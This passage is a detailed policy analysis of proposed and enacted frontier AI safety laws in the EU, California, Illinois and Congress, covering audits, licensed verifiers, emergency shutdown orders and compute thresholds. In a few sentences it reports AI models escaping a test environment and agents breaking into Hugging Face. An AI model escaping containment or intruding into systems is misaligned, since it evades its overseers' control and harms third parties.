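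But lobbying is only part of the explanation. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that the necessary tests were immature, and even Anthropic, which gave the bill qualified support, worried about having auditors check "reasonable care". Later drafters seem to have accepted Anthropic's point, since auditors under Illinois's law check procedures rather than reasonable care.

Congress took up audits seriously only after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bullock notes that Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the first major bill, gave Mythos as her reason for backing it. More bills followed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. These events made more legislators willing to try audits without making auditing any easier, which suggests that politics was the larger obstacle in 2024, though it does not show that SB 1047's audits would have worked.

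### Audits and evaluations compared

An independent audit checks whether a developer followed its required procedures, while an external evaluation tests what a model can do and how safe it is. A developer can therefore pass an audit and still release a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would add a review of whether the developer's safety measures are good enough.

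| Regime | What the outsider does | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Checks compliance with every duty, including reasonable care | Yearly from 2026 | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Audits the developer | Yearly from 2030 | Cut before passage |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests the model | For each new model, with exceptions | In use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Checks that the developer followed the required procedures | Yearly from 2028 | Signed |
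| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Checks compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | Pending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Judges whether safety measures are adequate | At least every six months | Pending |

The European Code focuses most directly on the model itself. Outside evaluators should get enough time, adequate computing power, the results of earlier tests and a version of the model with few safeguards, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They may also see the model's internal signals, if the developer can provide this access securely. A developer should bring them in again at least every six months for its most capable models.

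Besides exempting models no more dangerous than an existing one, the Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but it can leave a new and more capable model untested by anyone outside the company.

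### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315, formally the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, covers the same large frontier developers as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, two years after SB 1047's audits would have begun.

Under METR's reading, the auditor determines whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and published the required model reports. The auditor must know about frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures, recommend corrections and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted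 copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing whether each model can help users with pathogens before releasing it. An auditor can find that the company skipped the test, ran it a week after release or left a bad result out of its published report. Without an audit, outsiders could learn this only from an employee. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the test was too easy, and if the framework says only that the company "may consider" testing, the auditor has almost nothing to check. The Illinois audit therefore makes specific promises more reliable, but companies have the same reason as before to avoid making them.

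The rest of the law resembles California's and New York's. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay fees to operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day. The act also bars cities and counties from making their own frontier AI rules. Its whistleblower provisions go further than California's in one respect, because they amend the state's general whistleblower law to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the act and don't specify who must receive the disclosure. METR therefore thinks they may cover disclosures to the press.

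### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress repeatedly proposed outside checks in the second half of 2026. The table shows the main proposals as of early December, except for the Senate talks, whose details date from September.

| Proposal | Outside check | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws | Backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Licensed verifiers | No clear power | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Obernolte, Trahan | Discussion draft; its sponsors reworked the frontier parts into the FRONTIER Act |
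| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary | Displaces laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Three House members from each party | In committee |
| Senate talks, September | Negotiators disagree on who should test | Government may block a release; company may sue | Displaces state AI laws | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | No text published |
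| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators without licences | Only if officials prove imminent catastrophic risk in court | Displaces some laws | Anthropic | Leaked; Anthropic promised changes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent verifiers | Government may block dangerous models | Leaves stronger laws in place | Trahan | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary may block a release | Leaves stronger laws in place | Jacobs, Beyer, Maloy | Discussion draft |
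| MONITOR Act, December | Independent verifiers | Release requires approval | Leaves stronger laws in place | Schiff | Introduced |

None of these proposals has become law. Any bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Great American AI Act

In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the first of these proposals, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would have given CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to make rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that large developers would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The verifier would have checked the company's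 compliance and whether it was doing enough about catastrophic risk.

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but did not want Congress to pass it as written. He could not tell what would happen to a company if the verifier found its safety measures inadequate. The draft would have penalised a developer for failing to hire a verifier or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice.

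His larger objection was to preemption. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, a phrase no earlier federal law had used. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave Illinois's audit law in place. But Roll Call (2026) found that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as ones the bill would "federalize". Bullock thought courts would probably read "specifically regulating" even more broadly. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained in the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

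Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, argued that any preemption should cover only the job Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. It also argued that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. Bullock, too, was willing to trade state audit and disclosure rules directly for stronger federal ones.

### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

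Seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put more duties on bigger companies. All frontier developers would publish model reports and report incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the yearly auditor certifies only that a company follows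 the framework it chose, while the verifier judges whether its safety practices are adequate.

The verifier's review would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it will do about the problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
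4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends the government its response with the verifier's opinion.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Without such a finding, the company must still respond to each report, but the bill leaves later regulations to define when it must fix a problem. These provisions only partly answer Bullock's objection to the June draft.

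Under the verifier's standard, risk reduction is "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Its expected harm is $10 billion a year, so it would easily pass a simple comparison of expected benefit and harm. Many people would still refuse that gamble, especially as the benefits go largely to the company and its customers while the disaster could hit anyone. The bill would let a verifier give large disasters extra weight, but it does not require that.

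### Emergency orders

The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order would cost the company up to $10 million a day.

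This procedure would address many complaints about the Fable 5 shutdown. Unlike the letter to Anthropic, an order under the bill would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law on those grounds, though they might still invoke it by citing another reason, such as foreign espionage.

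Under the bill, however, Anthropic could not have challenged a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days, so the whole episode would have fallen within the provisional period.

A separate bill would make sure companies can obey such an order. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The act would revive SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to take emergency action. According to Tom's Hardware, a company that defied a shutdown order would face penalties of up to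 $20 million a day.

### What would replace the state laws

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people use AI and laws protecting children. California's special protections for whistleblowers would probably survive because they fall outside the preempted subjects. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue companies under the federal law.

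The clause still has problems. It is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. It stops states from imposing "new" obligations, which could be read to spare laws already in force, yet the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Preemption would begin immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, a company might have no duty to publish a framework under either state or federal law.

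In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, also asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements were ready. It still called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. In the same collection, Bullock went further, calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, considered it a step in the right direction with important issues left to settle.

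Despite the praise, the bill did not advance through Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

### The Senate and the companies

In September senators discussed a duty of care, the part of SB 1047 that had drawn the most resistance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and their developers could contest the decision in federal court. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

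Cruz took part in the talks a year after promoting a moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate plan would have given him much of what he wanted then, because it would also have overridden state AI laws. It would have brought back the central duty in SB 1047 on the condition that states could not impose their own version of it.

OpenAI's position also shifted. It called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party reviews. The endorsement is consistent with OpenAI's earlier preference for federal rules. It was also a smaller concession than it might seem, because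 Illinois already required audits and the federal bill would have replaced that requirement.

After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. In October Politico published a bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that to block a release, officials would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

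Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent. He thought the company had put its business interests first. Anthropic's wish for a judge's approval is understandable, since it had just been through a sudden and poorly explained shutdown, but it also had the most to gain from it.

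Under Anthropic's draft bill, a dangerous model could stay available while the government prepared its case and waited for a judge, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a safe model could stay suspended for weeks before the company reached a court. Which rule is better may depend on whether the mistake can be reversed. A company can restore a suspended service, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once others have downloaded them, so the argument for acting before a judge rules is strongest just before a developer publishes the parameters.

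### The November and December bills

The next proposals were stricter and left more power with the states. On 19 November Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception," Jacobs said (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and said states could adopt stronger protections. Maloy stressed clear rules and an outside check on companies' work, and also wanted Utah to stay free to pass its own laws.

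A fuller draft followed within two weeks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it the toughest of three serious bills then under consideration. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for some unintended harms their models caused to other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

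The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive of the three bills and included no binding federal safety standards. None of them would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

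Dropping preemption may make these bills harder to pass. Preemption was the main thing Republicans gained from the original FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, Maloy, but needed many more votes for a majority. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

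### Too few auditors, paid by their clients

Any audit law needs auditors who understand frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies they would have to audit. In comments on a proposal for mandatory testing, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that private assessors would have to build a new industry from scratch. It suggested that a government team might be faster and more independent, with only about five frontier developers to check.

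Supporters of private verifiers can argue that a few capable organisations would be enough, since the July FRONTIER Act would let verifiers hire specialists for parts of a review. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification, argued in Trahan's collection that a competitive market would keep pace with the technology better than fixed rules. But such a market might start slowly. The bill would give officials 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one was licensed. If officials took the full 180 days, a company could wait about 18 months from enactment before hiring one.

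The White House is allowing less time. According to Hashim and colleagues, its SI Force (for "super intelligence") has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If developers meet the deadline, the quality of the first audits will be an early sign of whether there are enough qualified auditors.

Developers would also choose and pay most of these auditors. Bullock expects the Illinois system to become a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the findings, but a company can still replace an auditor that reports failures with one likely to report fewer. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed and blames the problem on the state's limited capacity, since the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules for auditors.

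The July FRONTIER Act would deal with this by licensing verifiers, who would have to disclose their funding and show their independence from the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a developer it had approved turned out not to be controlling catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on the verifiers' independence every year.

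These are better safeguards than Illinois has, but another clause weakens them. It would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that injured or killed someone. This protection might persuade insurers and cautious firms to enter a new market. But it would also remove the threat of lawsuits, which, according to Bullock, is the only deterrent to companies hiring lenient auditors in Illinois. The safeguards would then depend on whether officials were willing to revoke a licence. Letting the government assign each verifier would address the conflict of interest more directly, but the July bill left the choice to the company.

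### Letting outsiders near the model

Developers worry that outside checks, especially external evaluations, create new ways for thieves to reach their models. Evaluators learn most from a version without safeguards, which is also the version a criminal would most like to steal. A procedural audit is less risky because the auditor mainly needs documents, records and interviews.

Illinois lets developers restrict copying, require confidentiality and make auditors work on company premises. The July FRONTIER Act has similar rules for its yearly audits. These measures reduce the risk of leaks but do not remove it, since auditors still leave with what they have learned. A developer could also use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing evidence. To limit this, the bill would require security restrictions on licensed verifiers to be narrow. Verifiers would also have to describe any important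 limit on their access in their reports, so that readers know they did not see everything.

### Blocking the wrong model

A government that can stop a release could do so by mistake or to punish a company it dislikes. If Anthropic was right that other models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, the shutdown took the product away from users for very little gain in safety. The July FRONTIER Act would have made such an order harder to justify, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a model to contribute materially to the harm. Where the danger is help with a weapon, the definition covers only help that isn't publicly available.

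The risk of abuse is harder to remove. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary and consult that person before acting, but could ignore the advice. A president who wanted to hurt a particular developer would therefore need only one cabinet member's cooperation. The Secretary would have to give Congress a copy of each order within three days, publish every final order and defend it in court, which would help expose an abusive order. But a provisional order could still set a company back several weeks against its competitors.

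Bills that require testing or approval before release have a different weakness, because they depend on officials to act on time. Under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through without finishing its tests. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the developer would normally have to wait, so a staff shortage would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

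## Which models and which harms the rules should cover

An auditor's or testing agency's workload depends on how many models the law covers. The EU covers several times as many models as California and asks their developers to look for a wider set of harms.

### How each law draws the line

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. It can exempt a larger model from the extra duties if the developer shows that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The Act's baseline duties start at 10^23 FLOP, according to CSIS.

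SB 1047 would have covered models whose training used both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), left developers to assess that cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. SB 53 keeps the 10^26 figure but replaces the cost test with a revenue test. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have the main duties, while smaller developers have only a few basic ones. New York and Illinois also use the 10^26 and $500 million figures.

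The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act sets a developer's heavier duties partly by how much it has spent on AI development over three years. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored it, argued in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that this spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. Another advantage of a spending test is that it can include the experiments and failed runs that come before a finished model, so the law doesn't stop covering a company just because it learns to train more efficiently.

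A pending Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would similarly cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold is aimed at DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. New York's legislators once tried to cover such models by naming distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. They dropped the idea, and CSIS points out that other techniques might produce small, powerful models that such a rule would miss.

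### What counts towards the total

Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, though neither stage does alone. SB 1047 had no such rule for its main threshold and set separate, lower limits for fine-tuning.

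The AI Act also uses a cumulative total of computation. Its recitals, which explain how to read the law, include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release in that total. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a large model to write training material for a smaller one should therefore count that computation in Europe but could argue for leaving it out in California.

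SB 53's wording is also unclear about companies that build on other people's models. A startup might download an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it slightly. On one reading, the original run counts toward the startup's total, which makes the startup a frontier developer.

### Two models under six laws

A hypothetical company with $5 billion in revenue has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now releases a newer one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A second company has only $200 million in revenue, but investors have paid for a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both companies trained their new models from scratch and sell them in every place listed here.

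| Law or bill | 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion company | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $200 million company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047 | Not covered | Covered if the computing cost over $100 million |
| SB 53 | Not covered, though the company's larger model is | Basic duties only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | No framework or audit |
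| FRONTIER Act, July version | Company needs a framework and yearly audit if it spent $1 billion in three years, and a licensed verifier at $10 billion | Company needs a framework and yearly audit if it spent $1 billion in three years |

The EU treats the two models alike because its presumption does not depend on revenue. In California, the small company must publish a short model report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework, although its model took four times as much computation as the other one.

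The large company does need a framework, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its newer model could be more capable than its older one and still not be covered. If the company then stopped selling the older model, its framework might not cover any model that customers could use.

Whether SB 1047 would have covered the small company's model depends on the price of computing. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training the model would take about 139 million chip-hours and cost $278 million, so the bill would have covered it. If newer chips did three times the work for the same rent, the cost would fall to about $93 million and the bill would not have covered it. These prices are invented, but a fixed dollar test does exclude larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper.

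### Whether size is a poor proxy

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. Comparing the number of models above each threshold gives some idea of how many a high threshold excludes.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts estimated only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to pass that threshold soon. By May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, still listed only three. CSIS names them as xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three dated from 2025, and Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington a month earlier, was not among them. About fifteen more models were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch can only count models it has estimates for, so the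 true number could be higher.

Anthropic has since supplied better evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Many used "considerably less" than 10^26, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The Shortform also notes Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

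Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. A fixed compute threshold would then go out of date faster. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, in a little over two years developers could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today.

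So Newsom was right that compute is a poor guide to which models are most dangerous, at least near the frontier. But he had warned about small, specialized models, and the models that fell below the threshold were general-purpose ones from one of the world's richest developers.

DeepSeek's models are closer to what he had in mind, though they are not specialized either. The Carnegie Endowment noted that they fell below California's threshold, even though CAISI's tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. The tests show weak safeguards more than dangerous ability, since a model that readily answers questions about weapons adds little risk if its answers are wrong.

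Researchers could test Newsom's warning directly by measuring how much specialized models, such as those for biology, help trained users with a dangerous task. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP helped as much as a frontier model, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would still not cover it, and legislators would need a separate rule for that kind of model.

### What follows for SB 53

SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a model report for a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or to apply its safety framework to one. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but does not require them to. Even its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk refers to risk from "frontier models", a category that excludes these models. Developers that publish detailed safety reports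 on them therefore do so voluntarily, although SB 53 was supposed to end the reliance on voluntary reporting.

Anthropic probably still counts as a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that McCandlish made the same claim only about "most" of the year's Claude models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26. Nesov is guessing about those two models, but one model above the threshold is enough to give a company of Anthropic's size the main duties. Those duties would then apply to only one or two of its products.

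The gap may also affect unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Kaplan's charts include three such models from Anthropic, the latest of which dates from November and is clearly stronger than Fable 5.2. If training these models took fewer than 10^26 operations, Anthropic does not have to send California the summaries of risk from internal use that it must send for models above that threshold.

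Outsiders usually cannot tell which models SB 53 covers, because developers keep their training compute secret and the law does not make them publish it. The attorney general might have to investigate a company just to learn whether it had broken a rule that applied to it.

McCandlish said Anthropic had regarded a compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June it had proposed 10^25 for large developers. He also said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left out the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the break-in fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But the law's narrow definition of an incident might have excluded the break-in whatever the model's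 size.

McCandlish says the lower compute threshold could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although it would burden Anthropic less than it seems to, because any Claude model above 10^25 FLOP that it sells in Europe already falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk. By Epoch's figures, the change would raise the number of models above California's threshold from three to about eighteen, before applying the revenue test.

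By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. An earlier draft of SB 53 also told the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS thinks that clause could have eased Newsom's worry about small models, but the final law omits it.

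SB 1047's yearly updates would not have solved the problem, because they could not have lowered the $100 million condition. At the invented prices used above, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Even with a compute threshold of 10^25, the bill would not have covered the $5 billion company's new model, which would have cost about $69 million.

### Compute as a first filter

Legislators still have good reasons to use compute, despite these problems. A developer can estimate it before training and compare the number with the threshold without a lawyer's opinion. A compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone from the rules. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods have since improved about threefold. If so, a competitor would still need 10^26 operations to match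 it, which few organisations can afford.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs pace their progress using limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before later training. Kaplan welcomed shared measures, but noted that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

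Thresholds based on company size are easier to check, since accountants already audit revenue, but they miss small companies with powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues had warned California about this. The best evidence on whether to cover smaller companies would come from testing whether their models have the same dangerous abilities as those from the largest developers. If they do, a company with $200 million in revenue should have the same duties as its bigger rivals.

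Compute works best as a filter for deciding which models need a closer look, and the threshold should be low if that look takes little effort. Requiring one more model report from a large developer is a small burden compared with the harm of missing a model that can help build a weapon, so 10^25 seems a better threshold than 10^26 for a disclosure law. A law that made companies wait for approval would need something more, such as a test of what the model can do, because it would delay every harmless model it caught. The EU's power to exempt large models and designate small ones is useful for the same reason, provided officials use it.

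The AI Office is well placed to determine from evidence where the compute threshold should be. Developers must notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, and those that follow the Code also file their test results. The Office could use these records to count how many models between 10^25 and 10^26 reach the danger tiers in their developers' own frameworks. California's threshold of 10^26 is about right if hardly any do, but ten times too high if many do. The records don't cover models below 10^25, so the Office would have to test a sample of those itself.

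### The American list and the European one

Legislators also disagree about which harms a developer should look for. American frontier AI laws focus on sudden disasters, and have listed them more precisely since SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, where the model gives expert-level help | Yes |
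| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, including by giving a person precise instructions | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Other harms | Any of comparable severity | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model | Any systemic risk the developer identifies |
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage for most items | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No fixed number |

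Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must materially contribute to it. Both laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

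The single-incident rule leaves out harm that adds up slowly. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

SB 53's rule on cyberattacks leaves a larger gap. SB 1047 covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a human criminal plans and directs seems to fall outside the law, however much the model helped. Help to human attackers was the concern behind the Fable 5 shutdown. Investigators could show how much this gap matters by recording whether a person directed each serious attack involving AI. If people direct most of these attacks, SB 53 leaves out the more common kind.

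CSIS compares the American casualty and damage figures with the EU's definition of a "serious incident". This exaggerates the difference, because the American figures define the risks a developer must plan for, while the European definition covers incidents it must report. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents is a fairer comparison, but the EU definition is still much broader. It includes serious harm to one person, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

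If a ransomware gang used a model to break into a hospital network, causing two deaths and $300 million in damage, the developer would probably have to report it in the EU. California would not require a report, because the damage is too small, the gang was in control of the model, and nobody had stolen the model's parameters.

Developers have good reasons to plan mainly for the worst disasters, since few people can run these tests and a company asked to test for everything may do it all poorly. Those reasons are much weaker for incident reports. Bommasani and colleagues wanted California's rules to generate evidence, and the state will get little if it receives reports only of disasters. The EU's reports should eventually show whether small incidents have the same causes as large ones. If the causes are the same, California would learn a lot from lowering its reporting threshold, even if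 it kept the 50-person test for safety frameworks.

The clearest disagreement about which harms to cover is over harmful manipulation. The Code covers models that could distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do. Supporters of including manipulation can point out that a deceptive campaign might change an election result without killing anyone or damaging property, so it would never meet the American thresholds. Opponents can reply that nobody has a clear test for when persuasion becomes manipulation. In the United States, a rule about persuasive speech would also invite a First Amendment challenge.

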